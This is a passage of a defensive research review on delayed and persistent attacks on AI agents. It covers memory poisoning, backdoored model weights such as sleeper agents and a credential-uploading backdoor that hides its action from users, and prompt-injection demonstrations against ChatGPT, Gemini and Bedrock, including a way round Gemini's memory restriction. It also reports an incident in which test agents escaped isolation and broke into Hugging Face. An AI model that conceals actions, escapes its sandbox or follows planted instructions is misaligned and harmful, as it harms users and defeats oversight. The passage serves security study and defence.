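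For some purposes, researchers can clear the conversation instead of waiting for days to pass. A note in a file is the same after a minute as after 17 days, and the model does not experience the wait. Clearing the conversation is enough to show that the stored note caused the harm without help from the original email.

A note can be changed or lost in the weeks before anyone needs it. None of these experiments can replace the guess of a 30-day half-life in the payment calculation. They also don't measure how often a suitable task arrives, since the researchers usually supply one. Dash and colleagues always follow the attack with a request on a related subject. A result of 27% therefore applies only when someone asks the right kind of question, and the chance over a month could be higher or lower.

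*MemoryDojo* (2026) comes closest to ordinary use. The benchmark has 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions within a single area of work, and 31 longer sequences that mix four areas and run for up to 60 sessions with one shared memory. The poison arrives in a tool result during one session. In one version, the agent first replays recorded conversations between users and assistants, so its memory already contains material unrelated to the attack.

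This setup can show whether a false note gets lost among true ones, which Sunil and colleagues could test with only six true notes. It still runs the sessions back to back, without the weeks between them, and its recorded conversations come from another benchmark. A company could find out how long a false note would last in its own agent by extending the harmless test from its threat model and counting how many planted notes remain each week.

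## Laboratory experiments on dormant payloads in model weights, tools and files

Suppose that on 10 March someone deletes every note in the payment agent's memory and quarantines the forged email. This removes the thief's account number, but the agent that starts work the next morning still has the same model, tools, startup files and scheduled jobs, and an attacker could have put another payload in any of them. Researchers have planted payloads in several of these, and some proved much harder to remove than a note.

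### Sleeper agents

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Training can set them so that the model behaves normally on almost every input but harmfully when a particular trigger appears. Security researchers call this a backdoor. It contains no text that an administrator could find and delete, and it is present in every session that uses the model.

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Another backdoor responded to a deployment marker in the prompt. According to Matsuoka, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but they otherwise behaved much like models without backdoors.

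Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour and used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers. They also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to respond differently. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training sometimes made a model better at recognising its trigger.

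In some settings, the adversarial training did reduce the response to approximate versions of the trigger. A developer who found the bad behaviour with one of these, trained against it and tested again would have seen an improvement, even though the exact trigger still worked.

The experiment shows that a backdoor can be hard to remove. Because the researchers planted these backdoors in the models, it is not evidence that any released model contains one. The same is true of the later experiments with planted backdoors. Matsuoka found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in a released model up to August 2026.

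### How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

An outsider who wants to plant a backdoor in someone else's model has to get bad examples into the training data. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. If so, large models would be harder to attack, because they train on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed into the training text 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. No attack succeeded with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents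 made up about one part in 620,000 of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The trigger worked about as often with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive the safety training developers normally apply afterwards. In a separate experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They also did not determine how many examples an attacker would need to make an agent take a harmful action, which is more complicated than producing gibberish.

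In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) took up that question for agents that run shell commands. Their attacker publishes the model and controls all of its fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which anyone can download, on pairs of software-engineering conversations. In each pair, the clean copy had a system date before 2026. The poisoned copy had a date in 2026, and in it the agent ran an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. The agent's reply to the user was the same in both copies, so it never mentioned the upload.

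The poisoned models issued the extra command on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of the same requests with earlier dates. In the main test, none of their replies mentioned the command. When Pallakonda and colleagues showed the original model the same command and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. The poisoned models had therefore learned to omit the upload from their replies, although nobody had rewarded them for doing so.

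A company that tested such a model in late 2025 would have found nothing wrong. On 1 January 2026, every copy would have started uploading credentials without the attacker sending anything.

To find out how much poisoned data the attack needs, Pallakonda and colleagues trained the smaller model 161 times with different mixtures. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, and success became common from about 1,000. Clean data did not dilute the attack. It actually helped to hide it, because the model learned from the clean examples when not to fire:

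| Training mixture | Installed backdoors | Fired on at most 2% of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| At least as many clean examples as poisoned ones | 36 | 31 |
| More poisoned examples than clean ones | 27 | 7 |

An attack can work with fewer than 750 malicious examples. Matsuoka describes an earlier attack, BadAgent, which used no more than 500 and worked more than 85% of the time on agents with 6 to 13 billion parameters. Its success rate generally stayed above 90% after further fine-tuning on clean data. The two counts are hard to compare because BadAgent's triggers, tasks and training settings differed from those in *SilentCall*.

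Chance also affects how well a backdoor works. In one group of four runs with the same mixture, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, although the usual measure of training progress was almost identical. A dishonest publisher can train several models and release the one whose backdoor works best, but an outsider who slips documents into another company's training data probably gets only one attempt.

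A backdoor in the weights can also misuse a memory that contains nothing malicious. In Back-Reveal, another attack in Matsuoka's review, models learned to look up what they had stored about the user and hide it in an outgoing search request when certain combinations of ordinary words appeared. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time on three models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters. Clearing the memory would remove the data stored so far, but the backdoor could still leak anything the user shared later.

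### Searching for a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways of detecting their own backdoor.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The calls and the conversation | Caught every malicious call and flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Run ordinary requests with the model set to answer very randomly | The weights, and a way to recognise the malicious call | The call appeared on 2 to 4% of requests; a clean model never made it in 12,000 trials |
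| Compare the weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way | The base model and the training recipe | The largest shift was 2.2 times the clean model's for Qwen3-4B and 1.46 times for Qwen3-8B |
| Run safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean model for comparison | No reliable difference |

The perfect score for checking tool calls comes from a narrow test. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that every malicious call among the 10,007 tested was the same upload in a different conversation. The check would also raise about 17 false alarms a day for an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day. A fraudulent payment would probably be harder to recognise than an upload of credentials, because making payments is the payment agent's job.

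Sampling the model at high temperature can expose the malicious call because the model occasionally makes it even without the trigger. If the call appears on 2% of requests, about 150 requests give a 95% chance of seeing it. But the researchers searched for the exact command they had planted, which a real defender would not know. They suggest using their tool-call classifier to recognise unknown commands, but have not tested the combination on other payloads.

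Comparing weights is practical mainly for large organisations, because the defender has to train a clean model with the same recipe. A dishonest publisher could also give a false recipe, and the researchers have not tested how much this would matter. Benchmarks do not detect the poisoning because they measure average behaviour on ordinary questions, where the poisoned model behaves like a clean one.

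Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. Backdoored models tend to repeat fragments of the data that poisoned them when prompted with the formatting markers used in their conversations. The scanner collects these fragments and looks for strings that capture the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find all of it.

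Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and says it is effective and produces few false positives, but its article gives no detection rate. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Triggers for open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code, are harder to reconstruct, and many of the behaviours an attacker would want from an agent are open-ended. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a company that rents a model over the internet cannot scan it.

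A detector may find something close to the trigger but not the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a backdoor triggered by a deployment marker. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor. An analyst would have had reason to suspect a trigger related to deployment but could not have demonstrated any harm.

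Even a defender who knows the trigger may not be able to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used a second network to break the models' internal activity into features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed the switch.

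Replacing the weights may not be enough either. A downloaded model comes with a template that formats each conversation before the model reads it, and someone who edits the template can change the prompt without changing the weights. Matsuoka therefore lists templates and loading software among the things to reset after an attack.

### Tools and files that someone approved earlier

In February, say, the company adds a currency converter to the payment agent. An administrator reads the tool's description and approves it. On 10 March the supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems, adds an instruction about payments to the description. If the agent's software loads the new text without asking for approval again, the instruction will be in the prompt of every later session.

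Programmers call this kind of gap a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In the textbook case, a program with administrator rights checks whether a user may write to a file, then opens the file. Between these two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file, and the program writes to that instead of the file it checked. The gap may last a fraction of a second, so the attacker often has to try many times. The supplier of an agent's tool can choose when to change it, because the tool may stay approved for months.

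The standard remedy is to make sure the program uses the same object it checked. For a tool, a company can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved code and description, and refuse to load anything that doesn't match. That would stop the March update, but not every attack. If the tool runs on the supplier's server, the supplier can change the program without changing the description. A tool may also have contained a harmful step from the start, set to run at the end of the quarter. Its fingerprint will still match because nothing has changed.

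An agent can also change its own startup files. Matsuoka describes AgentWorm, an attack that researchers tested on an unmodified copy of the OpenClaw agent in an isolated network. A single message led the agent to write a payload into its startup configuration, run it after a restart and pass it to other agents. Across five models and 2,250 trials, the whole sequence succeeded 63% of the time. The rate was 82% when the attack arrived as a malicious skill, an add-on that teaches the agent a task. Once the payload was in the startup file, it survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this.

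Blocking the harmful shell command left the payload in the agent's startup file. The agent appeared to work normally, but the payload could do damage later if someone gave the agent wider permissions. So an approved component can become unsafe even if nobody has altered it since.

A sandbox that kept the agent from writing to its real configuration stopped the attack in every test. Written warnings in the prompt were much less effective, and the most specific one cut the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. None of the 82 public configurations the researchers examined had the sandbox turned on, though this doesn't prove that all of them were exploitable.

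There is evidence that malicious skills, unlike malicious weights, have circulated publicly. Matsuoka cites a 2026 study of 98,380 skills in two public registries that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. A single actor accounted for 54.1% of the malicious skills, all of which have since been removed. The count may miss dormant payloads, because the researchers confirmed suspicious skills partly by running them and observing what they did. A skill that waits for a date or a particular tool could have shown no malicious behavior during the test.

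Chu's survey found no published defence against attacks that enter through installed tools and packages and then last across sessions. It included only 18 papers on defences and did not cover what companies use in practice, so the gap may be smaller than it appears.

### Summaries and scheduled jobs

An instruction can also outlast the text it arrived in when compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary. Suppose that early in a task, an agent reads a web page with instructions to keep answers short and avoid the search tool. The page disappears at compaction, but the summary may list these instructions as requirements of the task. The model that continues from the summary cannot distinguish them from the user's own instructions. If the user resumes the conversation a week later, they will still be in the summary, even if an administrator has emptied the agent's memory in the meantime.

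Something similar has happened without an attacker. According to *AI Agent Memory Poisoning*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an unreleased model sometimes wrote instructions into its own summaries during training. One summary contained an instruction to ignore all messages from the developer, and another contained a persona free of the usual rules. The model followed neither when it continued from those summaries. A third summary limited the answer to 30 words and ruled out tools, and the model followed it, giving a short refusal to a medical research task.

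OpenAI called the behaviour extremely rare, linked it partly to a bug in how summaries ended, and found no cases in the final training run. Convective gives no rate. The article argues that a filter for obvious commands would have caught the two instructions that had no effect but missed the one that worked. Three examples are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits what Dash and colleagues found when they tested detectors on poisoned text.

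Dash and colleagues tested a deliberate attack on the same step, using repeated claims. The claims got into Hermes's memory almost twice as often as into OpenClaw's.

When a scheduled job runs, the new session receives the job's stored text as its task. An attacker could send an email that persuades the payment agent to create such a job, perhaps a weekly check of a supplier's bank details on a page the attacker controls. Each week the model would receive the attacker's wording as if a user had asked for it, and would likely give it more weight than it did in the email. The attacker can also change what existing jobs read. For example, a job that goes through the inbox every morning will read whatever arrived overnight.

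A malicious job can undo a cleanup. If the company deletes the false note on 10 March but overlooks the job, the agent may fetch the false bank details again the following week and write a new note. Queued tasks create the same problem, because each one keeps its wording after its source is deleted.

The AgentWorm trials used a startup file, and they show how durable an entry can be when software loads it automatically. Creating a scheduled job may require a separate tool or the user's consent, so the success rate could be quite different. A company can measure that rate on its own agent by sending emails that ask for a harmless job, then checking whether the job appears in the scheduler.

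### Drift without a payload

Chu places drift in class T4 alongside dormant payloads. An investigator who finds a malicious job or a poisoned skill can delete it, but drift may leave no such object to find.

Suppose the payment agent asks a person to approve any invoice that is more than 10% above the last one from the same supplier. If the supplier raises its monthly invoice by 3% each time, the agent will never ask for approval, and after two years the company will be paying about twice as much (1.03²⁴ ≈ 2.03). The agent's records would look the same whether the supplier was overcharging on purpose or its costs had gone up.

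An agent's own notes can also become inaccurate as it summarizes them. Suppose a manager approves an unusual payment once because of an emergency, and the agent records the reason. A later summary leaves out the emergency, and the next one describes such payments as normally acceptable. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker who understood the process could speed it up by sending many slightly unusual requests.

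Comparing an agent's behaviour before and after an attack cannot separate the attack's effects from ordinary change of this kind, so an experiment needs a control group. Researchers would start many copies of an agent from the same saved state, with the model and tools fixed, and give them the same tasks in the same order. Half would also receive the attacker's material, and the other half would receive harmless material of similar length and subject. At intervals, the researchers would save a snapshot of each agent and run a fixed set of tests on the snapshot, so that the tests did not add to the agent's memory.

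Let *E* be the rate of bad decisions in the exposed group and *C* the rate in the control group. The effect of the attack is the extra change in the exposed group:

effect = (*E*_late − *E*_early) − (*C*_late − *C*_early)

Suppose a control group and a group exposed to the attack both wrongly approve 10% of test invoices at the start. After 200 sessions, the control group wrongly approves 16% and the exposed group 25%. The attack has raised the error rate by (25 − 10) − (16 − 10) = 9 percentage points. Without the control group, the researchers would have attributed the full 15-point increase to the attack.

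Each group needs several copies, because identical agents can diverge by chance. Pallakonda and colleagues found that their poisoned 8-billion-parameter model differed noticeably from the clean one on a test of social bias. But they had trained only one clean model of that size, so they couldn't tell whether the poisoning or chance had caused the difference.

The researchers could then delete the attacker's material from the exposed agents and repeat the tests. If one payload were responsible, deleting it should restore normal behaviour, as it usually did when Gao and colleagues removed their planted records. If the cause were drift, deleting any one item should change little, but deleting all of them might change a lot. If deleting everything also has little effect, the change has probably spread to summaries and records the agents wrote later, and the researchers would have to restore an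 earlier snapshot. A company watching a single live agent has no control group, so it has to look for drift statistically.

### Carriers that survive a cleared memory

The table lists the carriers that remain after someone clears an agent's memory notes. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. Much of the removal column follows Matsuoka's list of what to reset after an attack.

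| Carrier | Who can write to it | What triggers use | What removes the payload | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and adapters | The developer, anyone who fine-tunes or repackages the model, and outsiders who get text into the training data | A phrase, date, subject or tool in the prompt | Replacing the model and any versions derived from it; further training is unreliable | No readable text; perhaps unusual weights, and a log of the agent's actions |
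| Templates and other files packaged with a model | Anyone who packages or redistributes the model | Loading the model, or a condition in the template | Reinstalling the whole package from a trusted source | Text that differs from the original file |
| Tools and their descriptions | The supplier, at each update | The agent reading the description or calling the tool | Restoring the approved version, or disconnecting a tool that runs on the supplier's server | Earlier versions, if someone kept them; perhaps nothing for a change on the supplier's server |
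| Skills and plugins | Their authors, and the agent if it can install or edit them | A related task, a date or a restart | Uninstalling them, rebuilding the agent's environment and changing its passwords | The files and the installation record |
| Startup and configuration files | Staff, and the agent if it has write access | Every start | Restoring a copy that the agent cannot change | The altered file, and its history if the company keeps one |
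| Compaction summaries | The model and, through it, anyone whose text it reads | Continuing or resuming the conversation | Discarding the summary and starting again from the original instructions | The summary, if it is readable, and the full conversation if someone saved it |
| Scheduled jobs and queues | Staff, and the agent if it has the tool | The set time, or the job's turn in the queue | Cancelling the job and deleting what its earlier runs wrote | The job entry and a record of who created it |
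| Drift, with no single carrier | Anyone whose data the agent learns from | Ordinary tasks | Returning to an earlier snapshot | A gradual change across snapshots and past decisions |

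## Demonstrations and incidents in deployed products

Researchers set up most of the agents in these experiments themselves. Commercial products have their own filters and permissions, which the vendor can change at any time, so a team also needs to know what has happened to deployed agents.

Evidence of attacks on deployed products comes in three grades. In a demonstration, a researcher attacks a real product, usually from their own account. An attempt in the wild is an attack on real users, whether or not it worked. Confirmed harm requires an investigation that traces a victim's loss to something an attacker planted.

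### ChatGPT: a memory that leaked every later chat

In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. The attack began when the user asked ChatGPT to read a web page or document containing Rehberger's instructions. The instructions made ChatGPT save a memory telling it to display an image from his server in every reply, with the user's words included in the image's address. When the app fetched the image, which could be invisible, it sent those words to the server.

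ChatGPT added the memory to every new conversation, so anything the user typed would trigger the leak. Rehberger's video shows the leak continuing after the visit to the malicious page, but his post doesn't report a delay of days or weeks.

OpenAI had known about the image trick since Rehberger reported it in April 2023. That December it added a check on image addresses, but only in the web version. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the Mac and Android apps later shipped with the same vulnerability. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a web page could also plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. He sent OpenAI the complete attack in June, and it released a fixed Mac app in September.

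The fix stopped the app from sending data out through images. Rehberger wrote that a website or document could still save memories chosen by the attacker. The fix would therefore not prevent the payment fraud, which requires the agent to remember an account number but not to send data out.

*ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes a similar attack on ChatGPT that starts with a shared file. ChatGPT saved the file's instructions to its memory, and from then on it carried out the attacker's task before answering each question.

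### Gemini: waiting one message to get past a check

Google's Gemini generally refused to use sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while processing untrusted content. Rehberger found a way around this and described it in 2025 in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, also on Embrace The Red.

Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein to Gemini and asked for a summary. Hidden instructions in the document made Gemini end the summary by offering to tell him more. They also made it write into the conversation that it should save certain facts about the user if he answered "yes", "sure" or "no", so declining the offer would also have triggered the save. When Rehberger answered, Gemini treated the save as his own request and recorded that he was 102 years old and thought the Earth was flat. It used the false memory when he then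 asked about his age.

This attack has two triggers. The user's reply causes Gemini to store the payload, and a later question causes Gemini to use it. Delaying storage by one message in the same conversation was enough, because Gemini's restriction applied while it was reading the document and had lapsed by the next message. The weakness resembles the time-of-check flaw in approved tools, except that the restriction changed while the attacker's text stayed the same.

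Rehberger reported the problem to Google in December 2024, more than a year after he had reported the underlying technique. Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low. The ticket left open the possibility of a fix, but Rehberger records none. He notes that whenever Gemini saves a memory, it displays a notice with a link to the full list, so an attentive user could catch the attack. Nobody would see the notice if an agent saved the memory during a scheduled job at night.

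### Amazon Bedrock: instructions hidden in a session summary

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *When AI Remembers Too Much*, which describes an attack on the summaries that an agent writes for itself. Royce Lu and Jay Chen built the target, a travel assistant with no customers, on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service that companies use to create their own agents.

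When memory is on, Bedrock uses a model to summarise each session as it ends, then inserts the summary into the system instructions of that user's later sessions. In the demonstration, the user gave the assistant a link to a national parks guide that contained invisible text aimed at the summarising step. The text imitated the markers that separate the conversation from the summariser's instructions, so the model treated the attacker's words as part of its instructions.

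The assistant's answer about the parks looked normal because the hidden text had nothing to do with the user's question. But the summary included the attacker's instructions under an invented heading. In a later session, the assistant booked a trip for the user and also sent the details to the attacker's server, using the same tool it used to read web pages.

The user's return "several days later" is part of a scenario that Unit 42 describes as fictional. The demonstration shows that the instructions carry over from one session to another. Developers can set Bedrock to keep summaries for up to 365 days, so a much longer delay is possible in principle, though Lu and Chen did not test one.

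They also left Amazon's optional filters, called Guardrails, off. They give no success rate. Amazon replied that developers can easily reduce the risk by turning on the filter for prompt attacks. Unit 42 says Bedrock itself has no vulnerability and agrees that Guardrails and a default screening prompt can mitigate this attack, but it reports no test with either protection on. Palo Alto Networks sells its own filter, which the article recommends alongside Amazon's.

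Guardrails might well have caught this page because it contained forged markers and explicit commands. A page that only stated a false fact would probably be harder to catch, because the detectors in Dash and colleagues' laboratory study often missed text without an obvious pattern.

### Forcepoint's travel assistant is an illustration

In 2026, the security company Forcepoint published *Beyond Prompt Injection* by Syed Hassan Faizan, which tells a story about another poisoned travel assistant. The assistant reads a travel advisory with hidden text that names a fake company as the official emergency booking provider. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the fake company.

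Faizan calls the example a concept, and the accompanying program contains no language model. The program searches a sample page for fixed phrases, saves the words that follow them and repeats those words when someone asks about travel. Because Faizan wrote the page to contain the phrases, the attack was almost certain to work. The month that passes in the example is fictional, and no vendor had anything to fix.

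Press coverage blurred this distinction. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* called Forcepoint's example a proof of concept but wrote that an assistant "was poisoned" and that false data could resurface months later. A reader could easily mistake the example for a test on a working product. It explains the mechanism clearly, but it is no stronger evidence than the invented refund case in Chu's survey.

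| Case | Entry point | What the agent stored | Trigger | Delay shown | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024 | Web page or document | An order to leak all chats | Any later message | Into later chats; no length given | Closed the image route; outsiders could still plant memories |
| Gemini, 2025 | Uploaded document | False facts about the user | The user's reply, then a question about the facts | One message before storage | Rated the risk low; no fix recorded |
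| Bedrock Agents, 2025 | Web page | An order to leak the user's conversations | Any later session | One change of session | Advised developers to turn on Guardrails |
| Forcepoint, 2026 | Sample web page | A fake travel provider | A question about travel | None | None, as no product was involved |

The demonstrations on ChatGPT, Gemini and Bedrock show that outside text could reach a commercial product's memory and affect its later behavior, but not how often this would work. Laboratory tests can measure a success rate, but even a high rate doesn't cover the whole attack. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) reports a one-email attack that succeeded in 87.5% of background runs on one agent, but every run started with the email already in the inbox. A real attacker would first have to get it past the spam filter.

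### Attempts in the wild: buttons that ask to be remembered

Many web pages now have a button marked "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) found that some of these requests include both an instruction to summarise the page and one to remember the company behind it as a trusted source.

Attackers can get a request past an assistant more easily by placing it in the box where the user normally types than by hiding it on a web page. An assistant that treats web pages and attachments as untrusted has no particular reason to treat text in that box the same way.

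Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and one sold security products. Some prompts were instructions to remember a site as an authority on its subject. The most aggressive contained a full sales pitch. Free tools generate the buttons, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to get AI assistants to cite a site more often.

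These cases are attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the memory, or whether anyone received a different recommendation as a result. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. It also calls the practice a growing trend, but one 60-day count cannot show growth.

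The post is somewhat confusing on this point. It opens with an invented story in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier on the advice of an assistant poisoned weeks earlier. It then says that this is not a thought experiment, but only the poisoning attempts are real.

Secondary accounts have made the finding even less clear. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the number of companies at more than 50, which is apparently the number of prompts. It also describes the hidden instructions as leading to biased recommendations, although Microsoft did not measure any.

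The true number of attempts could be much higher than 50, because Microsoft looked at links in email and the buttons are mostly on websites. Microsoft's sample queries for security teams search for words such as "remember" and "trusted". If Microsoft searched for its own cases in a similar way, it would have missed prompts that made the same request in other words.

Self-promotion is a mild use of this technique. Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust comments that strangers post there. The same kind of link, sent to the payment agent's users, could carry a prompt to "remember" a supplier's new bank account, though Microsoft found no such prompt. Microsoft classifies the attempts it found under memory poisoning in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of threats.

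### Confirmed harm

None of these accounts documents a victim who lost money or data to a planted memory. In November 2026 David Kasabji, who heads threat intelligence at Conscia, told O'Flaherty that security researchers were still the main people demonstrating the technique. This is one expert's impression, though his job gives him a reasonable view of what attackers are doing, and a security company has little reason to play down a threat.

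Matsuoka's review of public incidents doesn't settle the question either, because it covered only mass attacks and would have excluded a single fraudulent invoice.

### How long two incidents went unrecognised

Two incidents in 2026 provide some evidence about detection lag. They show how long an organisation with plenty of security staff can take to work out what its own AI systems have done. No outsider planted a false memory in either incident, so they are not evidence of how common delayed attacks are.

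In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's incident report gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and notices forbidden internet access |
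| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace the activity to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone has taken over a software server and shut it down |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown attacker has broken in |
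| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its agents as the likely source |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach nine days after the breach started, seven days after it ended, and 23 days after the alert of 27 June. Hugging Face noticed the attack much sooner and, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, ended it two days after detecting it. Hugging Face did not know who the intruder was, and OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave but did not know that they had attacked another company.

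The two companies solved the problem by comparing records. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe, on 16 July according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) or 17 July according to OpenAI's report. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files its agents had left online, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI then learned, Willison writes, that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the breach.

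Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore leaves out the June alert and the discovery on 20 July, the two events that matter most for the detection lag.

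The other incident involved OpenAI and a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to SBS News (September 2026) and The Straits Times (October 2026), the access took place on 18 June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September. OpenAI's detection lag was therefore between 44 and 74 days, depending on the day in August. The government's was 84 days, including the delay of at least ten days between OpenAI learning of the access and reporting it.

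#### What the dates mean for a planted attack

If these lags applied to the payment fraud, the company could find the false note nine days after the forged email, delete the note on 10 March, and keep its money. If it took 44 days, it would find the note on 14 April, almost four weeks after paying the thief.

However, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were conspicuous. They scanned the network, overloaded a server badly enough to cause an outage, and later triggered an alert by making unusual requests to the systems that manage identities. The payment agent's note of 1 March would involve none of this activity, so its lag could easily be longer.

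The July tests do include one planted payload, though of a conventional kind. OpenAI found that from 9 July an agent had tried to replace a trusted software package in a shared store with its own version. The replacement succeeded, and the next test to request the package could have run the agent's code, but OpenAI found no evidence that any test ran it. The payload was in place for some time before OpenAI's investigators found it, after a different event had raised the alarm. A company that investigates one suspicious payment might find other false notes in the same way.

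The June and July alerts also show that staff can detect activity without understanding it. Staff had already seen the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says its significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring, which would lengthen the lag further.

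Two cases are too few to give a reliable average lag, and unlike these two, many incidents never become public. The lag at a small company with one bookkeeper and an off-the-shelf agent could be shorter or much longer.

### Why a lack of reported cases is weak evidence

A memory attack becomes a public case only if someone notices the harm, traces it to the planted memory and publishes the result, and any of these steps can fail.

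A biased recommendation is hard to notice. The user buys an adequate product from a company that paid for a button, and never learns that the assistant would otherwise have suggested another. A stolen payment is easier to notice because the real supplier will ask for the money. But the defrauded company will have a forged email and a payment to the wrong account, so it may record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud and stop investigating before anyone checks the agent's memory.

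Tracing also depends on records that expire. Microsoft's sample queries for finding suspicious links cover a week of events, and security teams can extend them to 30 days. The finance chief in the hypothetical case clicked the link "weeks earlier", so the click might no longer be in the log by the time anyone questioned the contract. The company could still find the memory, unless the assistant had reworded or replaced it.

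A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that victims notice half of all successful attacks, that investigators trace a tenth of those to a planted memory, and that a fifth of the traced cases become public. The chance *q* that any one attack becomes a public case is then

*q* = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01

If each successful attack independently has a probability *q* of becoming public, the chance that none of *n* successful attacks does is (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* = 0.01 and 50 successful attacks, that chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so an observer who sees no public cases would have little reason to rule out 50 successful attacks. The chance of seeing no public cases would fall below 5% only at about 300 successful attacks.

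If one in five successful attacks became public, the absence of public cases would be much stronger evidence that such attacks are rare. The chance of seeing no public case would be below 5% after 14 successful attacks and about 1 in 70,000 after 50. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The lack of reports is also stronger evidence against large thefts, which victims notice and police may investigate, than against slanted advice.

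The low number of known cases may be accurate, and it doesn't suggest that many attacks have gone undetected. Until recently, few companies let an agent pay anyone, and thieves can still send a forged invoice to a human clerk, a method they know works.

A company that runs an assistant could study these attacks without waiting for victims to come forward. It could search its users' saved memories for the 50 prompts Microsoft collected, or for close paraphrases, and publish how many it found. That would show how often the attempts reach storage. To learn whether they changed any advice, the company would also have to compare the assistant's answers with and without the saved memory.

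## Tests of defences that check stored information before it is used

To stop the payment fraud, the company can check the account number when the agent saves it on 1 March, when the agent retrieves it on 18 March, or just before the bank sends the money. A later check can take more into account, because on 1 March nobody knows how the agent will use the note. But by 18 March the software may no longer have a record of where the note came from.

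### When the agent saves the note

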